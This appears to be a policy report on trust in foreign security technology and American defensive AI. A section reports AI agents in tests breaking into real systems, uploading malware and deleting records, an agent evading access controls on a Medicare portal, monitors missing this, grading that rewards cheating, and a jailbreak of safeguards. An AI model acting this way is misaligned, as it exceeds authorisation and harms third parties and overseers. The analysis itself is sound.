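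Covid may then have decided the matter in Huawei's favor. In February 2021 Brazil's communications minister asked Huawei executives in Beijing for help in obtaining vaccines. Chinese doses were in use by the end of that month, and about two weeks later the government announced that Huawei could take part in its 5G auction. Van der Westhuizen notes that nobody has shown that China made the vaccines conditional on Huawei's participation, and that opposition within the cabinet also mattered. Brazil did keep Huawei out of the federal government's own services. The United States had done the same with Kaspersky in 2017, removing it from federal computers but letting everyone else keep it.

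Both countries kept Huawei, so comparing them can't show what would have persuaded either to drop it. Ecuador's largest operator chose Nokia in March 2021, after the United States had offered to help pay off the country's debt to China. This is only one case, but it suggests that an offer of money can work when a warning alone doesn't.

### Chinese and Russian bans on foreign security software

A government that excludes a foreign product may fear spying, fear losing access to the product, or want to help its own companies. Asking what would satisfy the government makes it easier to tell these motives apart. A government that fears spying might accept a product that cannot send data abroad. One that fears losing access needs to be able to keep the product running without the vendor, and one that wants to build up an industry will be satisfied only by a domestic supplier.

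Reuters' *Beijing tells firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software, sources say* (2026) reported in January that China had told domestic companies to drop the products of more than a dozen firms. Three people briefed on the matter named 16 between them, including the American firms Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, CrowdStrike and Broadcom-owned VMware, and the Israeli firms Check Point and CyberArk. The sources said officials feared that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad, which is almost exactly what the United States had said about Kaspersky.

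Reuters could not establish how many companies had received the notice, and the Chinese authorities had not commented by publication. Three of the named firms, CrowdStrike, Claroty and Recorded Future, said they did not sell in China. Industrial policy can't explain a ban on products that nobody in China was buying, so the list may have been partly a precaution or a political signal. The timing fits a political signal, since China and the United States were preparing for a visit by President Trump in April. But Palo Alto Networks had five offices in China and Fortinet had three on the mainland, and their customers would now need another supplier, such as the Chinese firms 360 Security Technology and Neusoft.

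China had been replacing Western computers and office software for years, partly out of concern that foreign powers could hack them. The policy serves both security and industry, and officials don't have to say which matters more. China can do this because it has a large security industry of its own.

The fear of being cut off is clearest in Russia, because Fortinet and other Western vendors had already withdrawn in March 2022. On 1 May President Putin signed Decree 250, which barred state bodies, strategic companies and operators of critical infrastructure from using "unfriendly" countries' security tools, starting on 1 January 2025. An earlier decree required state bodies and many state-linked companies to stop using foreign software in their most important infrastructure systems by the same date.

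Russia also had good reason to fear spying and sabotage by countries that were arming Ukraine. Yet it allowed more than two and a half years for the removal of foreign products instead of demanding it immediately, which suggests that it had to balance the danger of keeping them against the danger of having nothing to replace them with. Russian vendors such as Kaspersky and Positive Technologies gained customers, though Russia had favoured domestic software in government purchasing since 2016, well before the full-scale war.

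### Palantir in France, Germany and Switzerland

Palantir is an American company whose software combines an organisation's databases so staff can search them together. It received early funding from the CIA's venture capital arm, and its customers include police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. Its software does not stop malware, but it handles some of a state's most sensitive data, so European decisions about it show how far American allies and neutral states will trust an American vendor.

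France's domestic intelligence agency, the DGSI, first bought Palantir's software in 2016, after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. French officials have long wanted a domestic replacement, and several French companies have worked on one. The agency nevertheless renewed the contract in 2019, and in December 2025 Palantir announced a further renewal for three years. France seems to have accepted a dependence it disliked because it needed the software and had no replacement ready.

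Germany is divided over the software. Police in Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria use it. Bavaria first had a Fraunhofer research institute examine the source code, and the institute reported finding no back doors. In February 2023 Germany's constitutional court struck down state rules on automated police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg. The judges were concerned about how much data the police could combine about people who were not suspects, which would apply to a German product too. Later that year the federal interior minister, Nancy Faeser, decided against using Bavaria's contract for the federal police. Her successor, Alexander Dobrindt, reopened the question in 2025.

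Switzerland has refused most consistently. In December 2025 the magazine Republik reported that federal authorities had turned Palantir down at least nine times. It also described an internal army report warning that the American government might obtain data from Palantir's system and that the army would depend on the company's specialists in a crisis. The first concern is spying, and the second is close to a fear of being cut off. Palantir disputes the magazine's account.

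Switzerland still has no national rules against high-risk telecoms suppliers, and one of its operators has built 5G with Huawei. Yet the Swiss authorities have kept an American product out of their army. This makes sense if they care more about who can see military data than about which great power a supplier comes from. A country's decision about one kind of technology can therefore be a poor guide to its decision about another.

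### American security products in allied states

Refusals like Switzerland's are rare among countries friendly to the United States. The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 showed who depends on American security software. It disrupted doctors' surgeries in England, stopped flights at Berlin's airport and forced a large hospital group in northern Germany to cancel operations. No allied government is known to have banned the company's products afterwards. Germany's BSI, which had warned against Kaspersky without evidence of an attack, worked with CrowdStrike and Microsoft to prevent another failure.

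Some allies have gone much further in accepting American technology. In July 2024 Australia announced that Amazon's cloud business would build a system for its top secret data, at a cost of at least A$2 billion. Amazon's government partner was the Australian Signals Directorate, whose staff had concluded that no set of controls would make a Chinese 5G supplier safe. NATO bought a Palantir system for its military headquarters in 2025. These governments know that many of the vendors they use are subject to American surveillance law.

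The allies' choices may be consistent. Australia already shares intelligence with the United States and relies on it for defence, so using an American vendor adds little to what Washington could already do to it. But this reasoning depends on the alliance lasting. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email after President Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court has since decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product, and European officials often cite the case when arguing for European technology.

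Allies' distrust of American products therefore now differs from American distrust of Kaspersky mainly because allies fear a cut-off. Many allied governments now think the US government could order an American vendor to stop serving them, though few seem to expect the vendor to sabotage their hospitals.

### Predictions for allies, non-aligned states and rivals

Judging by this record, a close American ally will usually accept American security products and restrict Chinese ones to some degree. The restrictions may be weak. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands all count as restrictive but still have a great deal of Chinese equipment. An ally is most likely to hesitate to use an American product when the product handles its most secret data, when losing access to the product would leave it helpless, or when it has a usable alternative of its own.

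The choices of non-aligned states are harder to predict from their politics. Brazil's government agreed with Washington about China but still kept Huawei, because the alternative was expensive and China was Brazil's largest customer. Such states tend to buy whatever they can afford from either side, so a supplier that offers financing has a large advantage. If they restrict a supplier at all, they tend to do so only in government systems.

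Rival governments refuse each other's technology. China and Russia have been willing to give up good foreign products, though Russia allowed itself time to find substitutes and China had many of its own. A rival without a security industry would face a harder choice. Iran bought Crypto AG's machines even after arresting one of the company's salesmen on suspicion of spying.

### Why AI may be different

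The studies of Huawei measured whether states would refuse a Chinese product when the United States asked them to. If the United States offered them defensive AI, it would be asking them to accept an American product, often one with deep access to their networks. A state that refuses Huawei to please its protector pays more for base stations but gives the protector no new power over it, whereas a state that lets its protector's AI into its power grid does give the protector such power. The strong effect of American troops and weapons in these studies may therefore overstate how willing the same states would be to accept American AI.

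States that rejected Huawei could buy from Sweden or Finland instead, which hardly anyone fears. This made excluding Huawei much easier for Europeans, though Brazil's operators thought even two alternatives were too few. No small, unthreatening country supplies the most capable AI models. A state that distrusts both the United States and China would have to use a weaker model or none, and the resulting poor defences would be a worse problem than slow phone networks.

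A hosted AI model is also easier to adopt and drop than a radio network. A hospital could start using one in days and stop just as quickly, at least until its staff came to depend on it. This might make governments more willing to try foreign AI than foreign base stations. But the vendor or its home government could also end the service in an afternoon, so allies who worry about a cut-off may be more cautious about AI than they were about telecoms.

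South China Morning Post's *China's hi-tech progress reshaping global politics* describes a study that found more than 60 countries using only Chinese AI surveillance technology, most of them in Africa and Latin America. Many governments, then, will accept a rising power's AI for sensitive work. But surveillance systems mostly watch citizens, and a government may be more wary of a foreign system that can read and change government networks.

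## What access defensive AI needs and what new risks it brings

How wary a government should be of foreign defensive AI depends largely on what the AI has to do, because the access it needs ranges from none to permission to disconnect part of a power grid's control network.

### Five uses of defensive AI

| Use | What the AI sees | What it can change | Familiar equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in public code | Code that anyone can download | Nothing | An outside researcher who reports bugs |
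| Scanning private code | The recipient's own code, sometimes with passwords left in it | Nothing, if it works on a copy | A consultant who reviews code |
| Reading live network data | Traffic, logs and possibly emails and files | Nothing directly | The monitoring half of endpoint detection and response |
| Recommending changes that staff approve | Code or live data, and how systems are set up | Whatever staff approve | A vendor's support engineer on the phone |
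| Acting alone to patch or isolate systems | The same | Anything it has permission to alter or disconnect | Antivirus that removes files without asking, but with far more discretion |

Nearly every bank, hospital and power company runs some open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic, an American company, uses its Claude models to search this code for flaws, which it reports to the people who maintain each program. According to Anthropic's running tally (2026), outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the models' findings by 2 November 2026 and confirmed 94.2% as real. That figure includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers may never bother to fix. The affected programs include ClamAV, an open-source antivirus, and DHIS2, which health ministries in many poorer countries use to manage their data. A recipient state can benefit by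 installing the fixes, without giving Anthropic any access.

Companies also scan their own code. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, a partner whose network carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

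The total of 10,000 may be too high. When reviewers checked open-source flaws that the model had rated as serious, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, their count should probably be reduced by a similar proportion.

For over a decade, the British company Darktrace has sold software that watches live networks, learns what normal traffic looks like, and reports anything unusual. A large language model can also read what people write, so it can connect a strange login with an odd request in an email. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. One success doesn't show how often the model misses a fraud or flags an honest payment. To catch this kind of fraud, the AI needs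 to see customers' messages and payments, which is more than most antivirus products collect.

Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and can propose fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Staff approval of these fixes is a safeguard if the staff have time to read them. An engineer who has to review 200 proposed fixes by Friday may start approving them unread, and the AI would then be changing the system largely on its own.

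Microsoft's Perception, in which one group of AI agents repairs the damage from an attack, comes closest to acting alone. The argument for acting alone is speed, since an intruder may need only minutes. But disconnecting a hospital's server to stop an intruder also prevents doctors from using it. Antivirus software chooses from a short list of actions set by its makers, such as blocking a program or removing a file, whereas an agent can work out a series of steps that nobody listed in advance.

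The American government wants these tools in place quickly. *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, described efforts to deploy AI models across critical infrastructure. He also told chief executives to find out which agents run on their systems and "what they are authorized to access". The head of a telecoms trade group replied that the models had become more effective "to a stunning degree" in six months, but neither man gave figures.

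A state that accepts only the first or second use will probably face pressure to allow more. AI now finds flaws much faster than people can fix them, and some open-source maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. A power company with 500 known flaws and three engineers has an obvious reason to let the AI write the fixes and, after a few months without trouble, install them too.

### Flaw lists and hosted models

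Unlike a virus detection from antivirus software, which is of little use to outsiders, an AI's report of a flaw shows where to break in. A list of such reports is a guide for attackers until someone installs the fixes.

Anthropic's own list is already long. By 2 November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source code. The company had reported 5,087 to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629 of them, about one in eight. Maintainers had probably fixed others without announcing it. The company had not yet reported roughly 4,100 findings that the outside firms had confirmed, though some of these duplicate known flaws. At least 28,000 more candidates were waiting to be reviewed or sent on. Nobody knows how many of those are real, because the reviewers started with the candidates that looked most serious.

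For each security flaw that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic first publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the flaw's details. The hash doesn't reveal those details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match it. Anthropic names the affected program only when the disclosure period ends, by convention 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. The hashes stop the company from quietly rewriting a report, but they don't show who has read it or whether a flaw is missing from the list.

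If an AI scanned a power company's private code, the resulting list of flaws would describe that company's own systems. The US Commerce Department worried that Kaspersky might come across new flaws while scanning for viruses, and an AI that scans code is deliberately looking for them. The AI's developer or the developer's home government could misuse the list to get into the power company's systems before the company fixed the flaws, and so could outsiders who broke into the developer.

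Most customers would use a hosted model, which receives whatever they ask it to analyse. Microsoft's Defender can often judge a file from a short description, but a model has to read code to find flaws in it. A power company that scans its control software with a hosted American model therefore has to send that software to the computers running the model, often in the United States. The developer may promise to delete the code soon afterwards, which reduces the risk, but the code and the list of its flaws will still have been on someone else's machines. American law may also let the government demand copies of whatever the developer keeps.

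### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

A developer can also weaken a hosted model for some customers or some subjects without telling them. Anthropic briefly did this in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with extra safeguards for the general public. If someone asked for help with a risky task in cybersecurity or biology, an older, weaker model answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic described a different approach to requests about building frontier AI models in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety. It later replaced that passage, but the programmer Simon Willison had copied the original. In theText Willison (2026) quotes, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would "limit effectiveness" by altering the request, steering the model's internal calculations or retraining a small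 part of it, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

AI researchers objected within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out Anthropic was still using its best model for the same kind of research it was hindering elsewhere.

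Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible. Willison also quotes the company's explanation that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower, the company said, so it could release the model sooner and block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records that flagged requests now go to an older model.

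The hidden limits had nothing to do with defence, and a hospital would probably never have triggered them. But the same methods could make a model overlook certain flaws, or do worse work for one country's power companies, and a customer would have great difficulty noticing. If the Fable limits had applied evenly to 0.03% of all requests, someone who sent 1,000 test requests would have had about a 26% chance of triggering them at least once, and would then have had to recognise that the answer was worse than it should have been. An expert who gets hold of an antivirus detection rule can take it apart, but a change to a hosted model stays on the developer's computers, so outside experts can't examine it in the same way.

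Outsiders learned about the Fable limits because Anthropic disclosed them. That is to the company's credit, but a developer acting on a secret government order would not mention it in the system card. The target of the limits also matters to other governments, because a frontier power could use this kind of limit to slow AI research abroad.

While an American order kept Fable offline, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* argued that allies will not adopt a model that its developer can silently throttle. This is probably too strong. Allies already use American antivirus software whose vendors could leave out a detection rule without anyone noticing, although those vendors have not announced that they would.

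### Models that entered real systems during tests

The risks described so far depend on someone deciding to misuse or weaken the AI. But in several cases in 2026, AI models broke into real systems even though nobody wanted them to.

Developers often test a model's hacking skills with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve secret text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. The company found a fourth case in August.

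In all four cases, the model was authorised to attack a fictional target and told that it had no internet access. An outside partner had built the exercises, and a mistake in their set-up had left the internet open. The instructions also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to target.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public library of programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied users' data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

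In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after a fuller assessment. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it was shown. Given clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise a real system.

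Anthropic now blames biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. The company found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did, and it could not identify a single cause in their training. It has also agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to attack anything, and says the safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. This is much less reassuring for defensive AI, because security teams routinely tell it to attack their own networks to find weak points. Anthropic also gives vetted defenders Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards removed so that it can do this work. A power company using Mythos 5 would be in a position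 rather like that of the testers.

Keeping the AI off the internet can't be the whole answer either, because an AI that has to protect a live network needs a connection to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took actions that nobody had authorised.

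Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated version of one exercise, with a rate of roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. A 30% rate would still be far too high for a system that can disconnect a hospital, though these rates may not predict behavior in a real network because the models usually identify such tests as simulations.

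Anthropic's new monitors, which can block a model while it works, reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic had already warned in the June system card that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, but it admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal how serious this could be.

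Agents can exceed their instructions outside a laboratory too. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned about an AI assistant that someone had asked to book gym classes. It booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal.

### The Medicare portal

The best-documented break-in to a government system happened in Australia. In June 2026 OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, gives the order of events:

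- **19 June:** The agent tries and fails to get private data from a national health institute. It then breaks into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, after searching through billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
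- **11 September:** Staff find the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw.

The prime minister's office learned of the break-in about three months after it happened and nine days after OpenAI's email. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read some program files and settings and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

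In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said that its models had entered Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" during training and evaluation. It apologised for the break-in and for its response. Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

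It is less clear why an agent would do this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes a similar case that month, in which an OpenAI agent got around the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The agent questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, then went ahead. A second AI model grading the agent's work marked some of the resulting answers as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that this kind of grading can teach agents to cheat, because an agent rewarded for an answer becomes more likely to use the same method again. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it accounts for the Medicare case.

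By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents, most of which it discovered months after they happened. It says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all of this work.

Australia had not installed the agent or given it any access, so a ban on American AI would not have kept it out of the portal. Foreign agents can still reach a state's public websites even if the state keeps foreign AI out of its networks. If anything, the Medicare case is an argument for finding such flaws sooner, which defensive AI is good at.

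### Errors compared with hostility

A government might reasonably treat an error more leniently than an attack. Accidents aren't timed to do the most damage, as sabotage would be. The developer usually wants to fix the fault and has some reason to admit it, as OpenAI and Anthropic eventually did. Developers can also measure and reduce errors, whereas years of good behaviour reveal little about a hostile vendor's plans.

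A hostile vendor's access does harm only if someone decides to exploit it, which may never happen, but a defensive AI can make a harmful error without anyone intending it. A vendor's friendly home government and good laws offer little protection against such errors, so Australia is as exposed to them as Iran. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model, the same misjudgement could affect many of them at once, as one faulty CrowdStrike file did in 2024.

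Suppose that each year a hostile vendor has a one in 1,000 chance of shutting down 1,000 hospitals, and a well-meaning vendor's AI has a one in ten chance of shutting down ten. The expected loss is one hospital a year in both cases. Most health ministers would still fear the hostile vendor more, because other hospitals can take the patients from ten closed hospitals but may not have room for those from 1,000. This difference would disappear if the AI's errors were likely to shut down hospitals everywhere at once.

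It may also be hard to tell an error from an attack. If an AI agent deleted a power company's records, a hostile developer could call the deletion a reckless error, and hidden behaviour that someone had planted in the model could look much the same. The victim would depend heavily on the developer's account, because the developer holds most of the records of what the agent did. For example, Australia learned from OpenAI about the break-in it had suffered.

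How much a state should worry about an AI's errors depends on the AI's permissions. A model that reads a copy of code and has no access to other systems can do little damage by mistake, so the main concern is who else might see the code and its flaws. If an agent acts alone on a live network, a state on good terms with the United States should probably worry about errors at least as much as hostility, because states have already seen agents make them.

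## How governments responded to American defensive AI in 2026

Most governments that dealt with American defensive AI in 2026 tried to get access to it. The European Union spent months asking Anthropic for its strongest hacking model and was still waiting when the US government suddenly barred all foreigners from using the newest version.

### Mythos Preview and the first European requests

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company thought the model was too good at hacking to sell to the public, so it chose a small group of organisations that agreed to use it only for defence. According to *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model* (Tolomia, 2026), the group had 12 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. Tech Jacks Solutions lists 11 of the launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft,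 JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

Outside the United States, only the British government was known to have Mythos Preview. Dubois and Murgia (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model before the launch. No EU organisation was included, and Semafor described a fear that this would leave the bloc exposed.

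Europeans could still install the fixes that Microsoft or Apple released, but nobody was using Mythos Preview to search for flaws in the software that European ministries and power companies had written for themselves. Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. Early access was therefore mainly a head start on attackers, and it became less valuable each month.

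The European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on 6 May, but Anthropic declined to attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes what officials told the committee. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the Commission's AI Office, confirmed that it had talked to Anthropic without getting access. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was fairly relaxed about this. He pointed out that companies were already fixing flaws with less sophisticated models, and predicted a few painful years but no "doomsday". Some politicians were more worried, and that month 30 members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, calling for ENISA to get access.

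The Commission wanted access to the model for oversight as well as defence. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that access to such models would let it "follow deployment of the model very closely, and address security concerns". A regulator would want the same for any dangerous product. Headlines about Europe "seeking access" covered both this kind of request and the different one made by a power company that wants help finding its own flaws.

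### OpenAI's competing offer

On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model for vetted defenders (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Four days later it offered the EU access to the model for businesses, governments, national cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office.

George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission that the company had started contacting member states. He wanted to make sure that Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended". Regnier welcomed the offer and contrasted it with Anthropic's position, saying the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but they had not yet begun to discuss access.

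Some large European companies already had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Raconteur names Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, the Spanish bank BBVA, the British security company Sophos and the German broker Scalable Capital among dozens with access. It also quotes the AI Security Institute's view that GPT-5.5 "may be the strongest model we have tested". If so, the EU's exclusion from Project Glasswing harmed it less than the headlines about Mythos suggested.

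Having OpenAI as a second supplier gave Europe some leverage over Anthropic but none over the US government, because both companies are American. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A European bank that used both companies' models could have lost access to the newest version of each in the same month.

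### The offer to ENISA and the dispute over EU systems

Commission officials flew to San Francisco at the end of May to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported the trip in advance. Anthropic agreed the following weekend to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 1 June an ENISA spokesperson told the Financial Times that access had "been offered but the conditions are still being agreed".

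People familiar with the talks told the newspaper that one condition still unsettled was how much access Anthropic would gain to the EU's own systems while ENISA used the model. This is the closest a European government is publicly known to have come to raising the same concern about American defensive AI as about Kaspersky, that a foreign company would have deep access to its systems.

The question was practical because ENISA would be sending whatever it examined to a hosted model. Anthropic was about to require 30-day retention of customers' data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. If similar terms applied to Mythos, the company would hold EU code and lists of its flaws for 30 days. ENISA also helps to run systems that collect manufacturers' reports of flaws. A model with access to those reports would receive details of flaws that nobody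 had yet fixed. Neither side has published its negotiating position, so it is unclear which of these risks the officials had in mind.

A source told Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, that the EU first had to set up a framework for secure access to Mythos (Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*). This suggests that Anthropic had its own concern, that someone could steal or misuse the model through ENISA. The Next Web guessed that the sticking points also included whether ENISA could share its findings with member states.

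The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Project Glasswing on 2 June are based in more than 15 countries. Most provide critical infrastructure, including power, water, health and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a list of 14 of the countries from the Financial Times's source: Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and seven EU members. European companies were therefore joining the programme while the EU's agency was still discussing terms.

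Anthropic's June offer to ENISA was almost certainly for Mythos Preview, or for whatever Project Glasswing's partners would be using by the time ENISA joined. The partners were using Mythos Preview when Anthropic made the offer, as heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* noted at the time. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* says the offer was for Mythos 5, but Anthropic did not release that model until 9 June.

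### The June suspension

Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research had already angered some users. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. Both came out on 9 June, but only a few Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5.

Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, describes an order to cut off access for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

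The directive did not cover Anthropic's other models, so some organisations kept Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and industrial control security firm Dragos. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, concluded that access depended on the wording of the export rule and not on merit. Constantin also describes ENISA as cut off, but the agency had not yet received access. An ENISA official had confirmed this in early June, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

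#### What set it off

The government has not published its letter to Anthropic, which did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic says researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. The company repeated the test on other models and reports that many weaker ones could find the same flaws, and that all the models it tried could write the same exploit code. These included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but anyone with the Amazon report could check its claim by giving the other models the same task.

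The US government may have had other reasons for the June directive. The Atlantic Council points out that Anthropic and Washington were already in a dispute. The company had refused contract terms that would have let the American military use its models for any lawful purpose, and the Defense Department had then labelled it a "supply chain risk to national security". The United States had previously used that label only for companies from hostile countries, and Anthropic is challenging it in court. Nobody has shown that the dispute caused the directive, but a hospital abroad that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access whatever the reason.

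#### The terms on which it ended

The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming work than before. Anthropic also made several commitments to the US government. The company will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers with them before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents these commitments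 as its own proposals, partly building on earlier work, so it is hard to tell which the government required. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune.

A foreign government could reasonably wonder what that means for its own use of the model. Anthropic agreed to take part in a vulnerability clearinghouse that President Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June, through which several American agencies deal with software flaws. The company did not explain which flaws it would share, or whether they could include flaws that its models find in a foreign customer's private code. European officials have criticised China for making companies report flaws to the state within 48 hours. Anthropic's participation is voluntary, and the clearinghouse is meant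 to get flaws fixed, but a European agency would still want to know what information passes through it before the agency's own software is fixed.

Lifting the controls restored everyone's access to Fable 5 but not to Mythos 5, although the Atlantic Council wrote that access had come back "for everyone at once". Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on giving Mythos 5 to its other partners, American and foreign. Foreign organisations therefore still seem to have depended on the US government's agreement after the directive was lifted.

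### Reactions to the suspension

Within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund reports that prominent critics called the decision an own goal that had pushed allies away and weakened their common defences. It also thinks trust between American and European security specialists survived, because they had worked together for years against state-backed attacks. Both could be true, since a German official can trust a colleague at an American agency and still not want a hospital's defences to depend on the Commerce Department.

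The practical damage was small. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and only a few organisations had Mythos 5, so hardly anyone depended on either. A similar order a year later would be much more serious if hospitals were by then using such a model to monitor their networks. Anthropic's customers also had no notice, whereas Kaspersky's American customers had about three months in 2024.

African governments learned about the suspension from the news. The Atlantic Council argues that they are more exposed than Europe because they have little AI infrastructure of their own to fall back on or bargain with. It compares their position to that of the 1990s, when American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and companies sold deliberately weakened security products abroad. The EU first won better terms for its members, and African countries benefited later. The think tank wants African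 states to negotiate for AI access as a bloc, since building their own capacity could take five to ten years.

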